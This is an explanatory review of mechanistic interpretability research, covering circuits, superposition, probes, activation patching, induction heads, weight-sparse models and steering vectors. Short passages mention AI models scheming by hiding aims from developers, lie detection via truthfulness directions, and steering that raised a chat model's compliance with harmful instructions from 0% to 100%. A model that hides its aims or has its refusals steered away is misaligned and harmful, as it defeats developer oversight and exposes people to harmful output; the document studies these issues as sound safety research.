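# From circuits to behaviour: can findings about the parts of a language model explain what it does?

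## What circuit findings are and what they would have to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network turns its input into its output on the inside. Its main subject is now large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the procedure that trains a model but not the computations the model learns, so researchers have to work those out afterwards. They do this partly by identifying circuits. A circuit is a set of a model's internal parts, together with the connections through which they jointly compute something.

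A typical circuit result concerns one kind of prediction. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced most of that choice to 26 components. People who rely on language models usually want to understand something else, such as why a model refuses harmful requests. Refusal is a behaviour, a pattern across countless differently worded prompts, and a refusal runs to whole sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that most current methods for finding circuits identify the computation behind one token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. It remains difficult to summarise the computations behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens.

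### How a transformer builds its output

Almost all of these models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises the vector at each position in the text. Each layer has two components, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "to" can take in information about "Mary" from earlier in the sentence. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

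Neither component overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, its value after n layers is

h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ is the token's initial vector, and a and m are what attention and the MLP added in each layer. A last step converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The model emits one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

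*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all the layers communicate. It also shows that each attention term splits further into a sum over attention heads, which work in parallel and independently of one another. This additive structure makes transformers attractive to take apart, since a researcher can ask how much each head or MLP contributed to the score for "Mary". But explanations of these contributions do not necessarily add up as the contributions do, because every layer computes its term from whatever the earlier layers left in the stream, so removing one early term changes many later ones.

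### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP, and its value rises and falls with the input. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron that has a high value at the word "blue" and a value near zero elsewhere. When a researcher changes that value, the output moves towards or away from blue-related words. Many neurons instead respond to several things that seem unrelated.

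For this reason researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a unit of a model's internal activity that stands for something a person can name, and it is usually a direction in the space of possible vectors. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. If features are directions, a model's activations (the vectors it computes while processing an input) are roughly weighted sums of them, and each weight is the strength of one feature on that input.

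Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the network stored more of them, in overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, but rare features are seldom active together, so the interference added little error. Researchers dispute how far large language models work this way.

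The usual tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that autoencoders trained on chat transcripts contain good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on general text mostly do not. The rewriting also loses information. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

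A circuit connects such parts. In the Mary and John case, the parts are attention heads, and the three main groups carry out a procedure that a person can follow. One group detects that "John" has already appeared. A second uses that signal to make later heads attend less to "John". The third, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. The parts can also be features, as in attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt.

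### Reading a property and showing that the model uses it

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from a model's activations. For example, it might take the vector at the end of a factual statement and predict whether the statement is true. If the probe is accurate, the information is present in the activations, but later layers may not use it. The probe may also be picking up something that merely correlates with the property. Evidence from probes is therefore correlational, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating it as a source of hypotheses.

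Researchers get causal evidence from interventions, where they change something inside the model and observe the output. Ablation removes a component or direction. For instance, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of attention heads with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which erased the information about who was mentioned twice but kept the grammar. Steering pushes a model towards or away from a behaviour, such as refusing, by adding or subtracting a single direction in its residual stream.

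Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the output of, say, one MLP with the saved version. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that MLP carries information about the landmark. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the test controls for what they share, such as the language and the fact that the question is about a location, but it cannot identify the components that handle those shared features.

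The direction of the copying also matters. Copying activations from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that does not can show whether those activations are enough to restore it. Copying in the other direction shows whether the behaviour needs the activations that were replaced. If either of two heads can do a job alone, disabling one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time for necessity will miss both.

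Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model uses to answer. They studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, on a task where the prompt tells the model to judge factual statements incorrectly. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Ablating 16 shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, although it disturbed the probe's reading far more. Ablating random features flipped 1%.

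The experiment also shows how much interpretation the results of an intervention still need. In a sample of 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the model became no more accurate. The features do influence the answer, but someone who saw only the flip rate might have wrongly concluded that they control whether the model is honest.

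### Four meanings of "adding up"

The claim that findings about a model's parts together explain a behaviour could mean at least four things. Each meaning implies a different test, and a finding can pass one but fail another.

The most literal meaning is that the parts combine into the whole. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of every attention head outside their circuit with an average. The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Researchers call this score faithfulness, but it compares only outputs. An explanation is faithful in the full sense to the degree that it matches what the model computes. Measuring parts one at a time can also mislead about their combined effect. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little harm to performance, but knocking out all of them together left the model unable to do the task. In their hardest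 test, Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The largest difference they found was 87% of the model's original preference, so the circuit was missing something the full model could still use when those heads were removed.

Explaining a behaviour can also mean coverage, where the parts account for most of the behaviour. The Mary and John sentences came from 15 templates, a small fraction of what people write about giving things to each other. Even within such a set, a circuit can approximate a model's average performance well and its performance on individual examples poorly, as happened in work that Sharkey and colleagues cite. Coverage could be worse for refusal. Barez and colleagues point out that finding one direction that steers refusal does not show that the direction captures everything about how the model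 represents it.

An account may also have to hold on new prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four standard tasks and checked whether a circuit found on one variant still worked on another. Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, the circuits transferred both ways in 43 pairs, one way in 86 and neither way in 7. One-way transfer is ambiguous, since one variant's mechanism may contain the other's. Faithfulness sometimes dropped steeply. In a task about which object is in which box, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 for faithfulness on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

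Rai and colleagues also mixed the box task with addition and extracted a single circuit from the mixture. It scored 0.70 on boxes and 0.92 on addition, even though circuits found on either task alone nearly or entirely failed on the other. A circuit can therefore score well while containing two different mechanisms, and a circuit found for a category as broad as "harmful requests" might do the same.

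The Mary and John circuit did better on new prompts in one respect. The circuit detects the repeated name, so repeating both names should confuse the model. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.

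The most demanding meaning is predicting what happens when somebody changes the model. Sharkey and colleagues hold that a good explanation should let researchers predict what ablating or activating a component will do. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the preference for "Mary" fell by just 5%, because other heads that are normally idle in this role began copying the name. Someone who knew only the name movers' normal role would have expected the task to collapse. The effects of further training are harder to predict than those of ablation, since training can alter the parts themselves. With an account of refusal that passed this test, a company could predict whether a model's refusals would survive training on new data.

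Researchers disagree about where to start in explaining behaviour, and they take four broad positions. The first is to identify features and circuits, then assemble them into accounts of behaviour. The second is to start from a model's representations of whole concepts, such as honesty, which researchers find by contrasting examples. The third is to explain behaviour at several levels and link those levels explicitly. The fourth is to judge an explanation at any level by how useful it is to people, for example in monitoring or correcting a model.

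## The case for explaining behaviour from features and circuits

Researchers who build up from parts do not say that circuits already explain refusal or deception. They argue that people can understand a model's parts well enough to check claims about them, and that claims about whole behaviours should in the end reduce to claims of that kind. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out the position using image-recognition networks, mainly one called InceptionV1. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

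- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, connect features into circuits. Researchers can understand these too.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. Olah and colleagues call this universality.

The evidence for the first two claims came from closely studying examples such as curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved lines at one orientation. When the researchers generated images to excite these neurons, they got curves. When they rotated an image, one neuron became less active and the neuron for the next orientation became more active. The weights also made sense, since earlier detectors of similar curves excite each detector and detectors of opposite curves inhibit it. Finally, the researchers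 set every weight by hand according to their own account, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals, which would be unlikely if the account were wrong.

Other neurons responded to unrelated things, including one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them covers 25 possible relationships, and its weight alone does not distinguish them. Olah and colleagues also described their evidence for universality as anecdotal, since they had seen only a couple of simple features recur across several vision models. Without universality, researchers would have to study each important model separately and start again whenever it changed.

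In the essay, Olah and colleagues also expected that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's overall behaviour down into statements about small circuits. A statement about a small circuit covers far less than the model's overall behaviour, but researchers can test it by editing the circuit's weights.

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explains why researchers should not simply start from the behaviour. Just before the layer where a vision model detects dog heads, it detects snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on that earlier layer will predict dog heads very accurately, so a researcher looking for a dog-head feature would seem to find one there. Olah expects researchers to move beyond single features eventually, as programmers moved beyond machine instructions, and hopes they will find larger structures made of understood parts. For example, a language model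 might contain a family of features for "token X in language Y", and a researcher who knew the pattern would not need to study every member. But most of Olah's examples of larger structures come from vision models, because superposition has made such structures harder to find in language models.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Induction heads provide the best early link between a small circuit and a large-scale property of language models. These attention heads continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, they make B more likely.

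The circuit needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a story contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. In the earlier layer, a "previous token head" copies information from each position to the next, so the vector at "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came before it. In the later layer, the induction head compares the second "Mrs" with these records at every earlier position. It attends to "Dursley", where the record matches, and copies information from that position, which raises the logit for "Dursley". A single head could not do this, because an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions involved, and without the first head the vector at "Dursley" would contain no information about "Mrs".

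The rule works for any A and B, so researchers test for it with random tokens. They feed the model a random sequence of s tokens twice and compute

prefix-matching score = (1/(s − 1)) × Σ A(s + i, i + 1), for i from 1 to s − 1

where A(p, q) is how much attention a head pays from position p to position q. Position s + i holds the second copy of token i, and position i + 1 holds whatever followed the first copy. A perfect induction head scores 1.

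Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. They measured this as the model's loss at the 50th token minus its loss at the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

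Among 34 models, those with more than one layer acquired in-context learning suddenly. Their score on a measure of in-context learning rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The change caused a visible bump in the overall training loss curve. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never showed the jump.

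To test whether induction heads caused the jump in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix information about the previous token into the current one. This lets even a one-layer model form induction heads. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in two-layer ones. They also ablated heads one by one in small models. In those without MLPs, almost all in-context learning, as they measured it, came from induction heads. In those with MLPs, induction heads clearly contributed, but the researchers considered the evidence only suggestive that these heads were the main mechanism.

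"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. It does describe heads in the largest model that copied random sequences and also did more abstract work. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another matched lines that followed the same template, with about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier lines. These examples make it plausible that a copying mechanism extends to more abstract patterns, but they don't show how much of in-context learning depends on it.

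Later work supports the account of copying but not the broader claim about in-context learning. That term more often means few-shot learning, where a prompt gives worked examples of a task and then a new case. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task, in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function vector heads. The two kinds are mostly separate, but heads that score high as one kind also tend to score high as the other, and earlier ablations had not controlled for this. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but kept the top function vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as little as when they ablated random heads. On Olsson and colleagues' own measure of in-context learning,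 induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the difference shrank as models got larger.

Many function vector heads began training as induction heads, so Yin and Steinhardt speculated that copying is a stepping stone to few-shot learning. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether few-shot learning requires the sudden jump in copying ability. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model without rewarding it for any token it could have predicted by continuing an earlier repeated pair, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences ended up 66% lower than an ordinary model's, and the sudden jump never came. But it learned tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". It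 averaged 19.5% on 34 such tasks, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the worked examples shared an answer with the question, it did better than the ordinary model, averaging 22.1% against 15.1%. Some weaker induction heads did form, so the experiment does not rule out that a little copying helps.

The link between induction heads and literal copying has held up better. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component. On sequences of 128 tokens, the rest of each model contained 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. This would be expected if the component replaced some of their copying. Induction heads are only part of the copying mechanism, though. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), ablating the top induction head clearly hurt copying in three small open models but had a weak or undetectable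 effect in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage.

Induction heads are a problem for the bottom-up position. Researchers understood this circuit unusually well, down to the weights in the smallest models, and still overestimated how much behaviour it explained. They went wrong in moving from the circuit to the behaviour, because they used one measure of in-context learning as a proxy for an ability that depends largely on other heads.

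### Full understanding and weight-sparse models

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, which some researchers had given up for more immediately useful projects. He compares studying a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the overall picture can mislead, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. Understanding a model's internals would help most when competing hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, such as when a model might be scheming (hiding aims its developers would reject). Gao also argues that knowing why a safety method works helps developers predict which changes to a model would break it.

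Gao thinks the field can measure its progress towards this goal. Researchers can replace a feature's activity with what their explanation predicts, or scramble everything a circuit supposedly does not use, and see whether the model still performs. On the strictest of these tests, every existing method scores zero. Gao takes this as a reason to work towards harder tests, but the scores also show that full understanding is far away.

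Gao's main example of progress is a set of models that a team at OpenAI trained to be easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe the models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, the team set all but the largest weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

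For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it when all other nodes were fixed at their average activity over the training data. A node is a very small unit, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the model also needed those nodes to perform the task.

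The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another registers whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. By comparison, the parts of the Mary and John circuit are entire heads with 64 channels each, and that circuit leaves the MLPs unexplained. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, as Gao acknowledges, because Wang and colleagues studied an existing model, while OpenAI's researchers built theirs to be readable.

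Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable systems. They worked out three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Anthropic's researchers use attribution graphs, which are somewhat less rigorous but can be applied to much larger models.

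Follow-up results have been mixed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, which is not true of weights in dense models. But Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results and found evidence that the circuits differ from the computation the model actually performs. The search favours any small set of nodes that gets the answers right, but the whole model may get them right in another way.

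### Predicting where a behaviour will fail

The safety argument for circuits is that they could help predict how a model will behave on inputs nobody has tested. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in a large test. It may be responding to the harm itself, or only to alarming words that happened to appear in all the test prompts. A description of its behaviour on the test cannot separate these possibilities. If developers knew the mechanism, they could tell which explanation was right, and they would also know which prompts to worry about. Olah compares this to the ideal gas law, which works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, an exception that can't be predicted without a theory of what the gas is made of.

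One of the OpenAI circuits gives a small worked example. The model has to decide whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is nested inside another. The circuit marks every opening bracket, and an attention head then averages these marks over all the preceding tokens:

depth signal ∝ (opening brackets so far) / (tokens so far)

A second head checks whether the signal is above a threshold, and if it is, the model writes two brackets. This works on ordinary short lists, but the signal is an average, which makes it an unreliable count. Gao and colleagues predicted that unmatched brackets earlier in the text would raise the signal, and they caused the model to make a mistake by adding a code comment that contained some. They also predicted that long lists would dilute the signal, since two opening brackets give an average of 2/10 after ten tokens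 but 2/100 after a hundred. The full model did write too few brackets on long nested lists, and its errors followed the strength of the signal. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. They may use the same mechanism, but the shared error does not prove it.

Knowing how induction heads work also lets us predict an error. In the opening paragraph of Harry Potter, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter", so an induction head would predict "Dursley" again after the third "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues' model got worse at predicting "Potter" there as induction heads formed during training.

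In both cases the mechanism pointed to a specific failure, and running the model confirmed it. An incomplete circuit is good enough for this purpose, because a wrong prediction costs only a failed test. Developers also want the opposite kind of assurance, that a model will not fail on any input of a certain kind, and for that an incomplete circuit is much weaker evidence. Let f(x) be the full model's preference for an answer on input x, and c(x) the preference that remains when everything outside the circuit is held at its average. Then

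f(x) = c(x) + r(x)

where r(x) is whatever the circuit leaves out. Tests can show that r is small on the inputs where researchers found the circuit. To predict the model from the circuit on new inputs, they need r to stay small there too, and studying c cannot tell them that. The search for a small circuit makes this worse, since it discards any node that matters only on other inputs. Damage can also change what the rest of the model does, as when idle heads took over from the name movers in the Mary and John task.

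The inference is sound if the account of the mechanism is complete. It can also work if researchers know where the gaps are and can limit their effect. Weight-sparse models help because their connections are few enough to list. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses 9, so a researcher could examine what might arrive through the other 32. The bracket circuit has many more to check, with 283 connections in its six channels and another 1,217 in parts that the simplified account omits.

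Olah aims in the long term to support claims such as "a model will never lie" by finding a complete set of features and checking them all, but calls this idea vague and highly speculative. One commenter on Gao's post thinks full understanding is unattainable, because answering even a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. The commenter grants that partial explanations might make answers more reliable, but thinks that self-repair, like that of the idle heads, makes this hard in practice too.

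Gao and colleagues suggest the narrower project of explaining how an existing dense model handles one important kind of task, such as refusal or deception. They would train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. In a first trial with a small dense model, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second trial, on a different task, had a weaker effect. Using a bridge to explain refusal would add another limitation, because the sparse model's circuits would describe the dense model only on prompts where the translation stays accurate, and an attacker would look for prompts where it does not.

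## The case for starting from representations of whole concepts

Circuit researchers begin with small parts of a model and hope to explain its behaviour later. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed starting with concepts, such as honesty, and looking for the pattern of activity across a whole layer that represents each one. They took the contrast from neuroscience, where one tradition explains thought through connections between individual neurons and another through patterns of activity in large populations of neurons. They built on the second because they judged that the first had explained simple mechanisms well but struggled with complex ones.

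Dan Hendrycks, one of the paper's authors, and the writer Laura Hiscott later made the case to a wider audience in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that language models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the smallest parts up. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere.

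Their other main argument is that a short explanation of a model will miss edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where the risks often lie. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. But this argument applies to any short description, including the ones Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. A direction in one layer is a list of a few thousand numbers, so it may miss edge cases too.

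Zou and colleagues also cite evidence that language models keep working when researchers remove entire layers, which they consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. This evidence rules out accounts in which every part has one indispensable job, but not circuits with backups, like the idle heads that took over in the Mary and John task.

### How representation engineering works

Suppose a researcher wants to find the direction for past tense, in an invented model whose activations have two numbers instead of thousands. The researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ in tense and as little else as possible, runs the model on each, and records the residual stream at one layer, usually at the last token. Two pairs might give these activations:

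| Pair | Past | Present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She walked" / "She walks" | (7, 2) | (2, 0) | (5, 2) |
| "It rained" / "It rains" | (3, 6) | (0, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Average | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) |

The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract one average from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋ = (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3)

Here μ₊ is the average activation for past tense and μ₋ is the average for present tense. The vector v has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives u = (0.8, 0.6), which has the same direction and length 1.

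Zou and colleagues mostly used principal component analysis (PCA) instead, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. PCA first subtracts the average of the points, which would remove the difference the researcher wants, so they flipped the sign of every other difference. The two points are then (5, 2) and (−3, −4), and the line between them again runs along (4, 3). With more pairs the two methods can disagree, because PCA finds whatever varies most, even if it is superficial. PCA also doesn't show which end of the line is the past, so the researcher needs a few labelled examples to work that out. *DISCO* (2025) describes the difference of means as the most common choice and cites several papers that found it better.

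To read the tense of a new sentence, the researcher measures how far its activation h lies along the direction, starting from the midpoint m between the two averages:

score = (h − m) · u, with m = (3, 2.5)

A positive score means past tense and a negative score means present. If "He talks" gives h = (1, 2), the score is (−2 × 0.8) + (−0.5 × 0.6) = −1.9, which is correctly negative.

To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

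h′ = h + αv

With α = 1, the activation for "He talks" becomes (5, 5) and its score rises to 3.1. Later layers compute from the altered vector, so if they use this direction for tense, the model should continue in the past tense.

Removing the concept means subtracting whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · u)u = (1, 2) − 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 0.8)

Every activation now has the same value, zero, along the direction, so that value no longer distinguishes past from present. But zero isn't necessarily neutral between the two tenses. In this example, the past-tense average lies 6.4 units along the direction and the present-tense average 1.4, so removal puts every activation beyond the present-tense average. If the model then wrote only in the present, the researcher couldn't conclude that it had lost the concept of tense.

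Prompts for abstract concepts need more careful design. Zou and colleagues asked the model to consider "the amount of" a concept in a passage, or told it to be honest in one prompt and dishonest in its partner. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough. Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence about a direction: whether it predicts the concept, whether adding it changes the output, whether removing it harms performance, and whether then restoring it recovers performance. A direction can do well on one of these and badly on another. For the concept of utility, meaning how good a situation is for the person in it, a direction from logistic regression (a standard kind of probe) predicted best but barely changed the output when added or subtracted. The difference of means did best overall.

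### The honesty results of 2023

The best-known results concern TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues tested three LLaMA-2-Chat models on a multiple-choice version. When they took the option to which each model assigned the highest probability, accuracy averaged 32%. When they instead chose the option that scored highest along a truthfulness direction, it averaged 57% to 61%, depending on which examples they used to find the direction. For the largest model, accuracy rose from 30% to as much as 70%.

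The researchers concluded that the models often knew the right answer but gave another, which they call dishonesty. The result shows that the activations contain information the standard test misses. It is less clear whether that information amounts to a belief the model withholds, because later layers may not use it, as with any probe. Part of the gap also closed when the researchers asked the models how true each answer was, which gave an average of 47%.

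Steering with a "contrast vector" raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 54.0%, a record at the time. The researchers recomputed this vector for each question by running the model on it with both an honest and a dishonest instruction, so the method took more than three times the usual computation. A fixed direction, as in the past-tense example, reached 42.4%, so most of the improvement depended on letting the direction vary with the input.

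A related direction distinguished held-out examples of instructed honesty from instructed dishonesty with over 90% accuracy. It was less specific as a lie detector, because it also responded to hallucinations and to passages where the model discussed what might follow from a lie.

Zou and colleagues also looked for relations between concepts. Risk is expected loss, so a model with coherent concepts should have readings that roughly satisfy

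risk = Σ p(s) × max(0, −U(s))

where s runs over possible outcomes, p is the probability of each and U its utility. They had a second model write five likely outcomes for each situation, read probability and utility from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, and combined them with this formula. On a logarithmic scale the results correlated with the model's direct reading of risk, especially in earlier layers. The top-down position needs findings like this, where concepts obey a rule that makes no mention of circuits. But this is a correlation in one model, and few of the later studies of steering have looked for such rules.

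### How reliably steering works

Steering can shift a model's average behaviour as intended while pushing many individual answers the wrong way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed difference-of-means directions for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They measured how steering with each direction changed the model's preference between an answer that showed the behaviour and one that did not. The preference moved away from the behaviour on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

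Steering worked best where the differences within pairs pointed the same way. In the past-tense example, the differences (5, 2) and (3, 4) both resemble their average, (4, 3). Differences of (9, −1) and (−1, 7) have the same average, but they don't resemble it or each other, so adding (4, 3) would be a poor way to change the tense of either sentence. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same behaviours, Braun (2025) concludes that a single straight line is too simple to represent many of them.

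Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the direction, but this may not hold generally. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) covers 50 behaviours, including personality traits and impersonations of public figures, and reports that measures of separation did not predict how well steering worked. It also reports that as steering got stronger, traits first became more pronounced and then faded.

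Another result from Braun and colleagues complicates the idea that a direction is the model's representation of a concept. They built directions for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the directions steered the model about equally well. Quite different directions can evidently push a model towards the same behaviour.

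Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

Side effects were already visible in 2023, when Zou and colleagues added a happiness direction to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and its compliance with harmful instructions rose from 0% to 100%. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects systematically for 67 behaviours in three open models. In each model, 15 to 20 of the directions did not reliably change the behaviour they were meant to change. Each of the rest also changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

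These effects were often asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Researchers sometimes check for side effects by measuring the similarity between two directions, but the similarity is the same whichever direction is steered, so it can't predict opposite effects. Similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and a direction's low similarity to the refusal direction did not mean that steering along it was safe.

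Anyone who only wants to control a model can naturally turn to prompting instead. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. No method that steers activations made the models express the target concept more strongly than the best prompting method did without also causing more side effects. In the smaller model, prompting raised concept expression by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered fluency by 0.01 on a similar scale. Steering with the difference of means raised expression by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26. On prompts in four other languages, steering this way raised expression by the same amount, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, to 0.58.

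The comparison may somewhat understate how well the simple method works. Yang and colleagues steered at one fixed layer, which they chose to match several of the newer methods, and took their concepts from a list of sparse autoencoder features, many of which are probably narrower than honesty. On TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues found that steering helped but asking a model to be truthful did not. Steering also has an adjustable strength, and the best trained methods expressed concepts more strongly than prompting did, but with greater side effects.

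### The record of circuit research and the replies

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their theoretical arguments with a list of methods that first caused excitement and then disappointed:

- Feature visualisation, which Olah and colleagues used on curve detectors, gave less tidy results for many other neurons, and typical images were hard to interpret.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to the output. Some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the trained network with random values.
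- One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but on a different dataset the pattern vanished.
- DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025.

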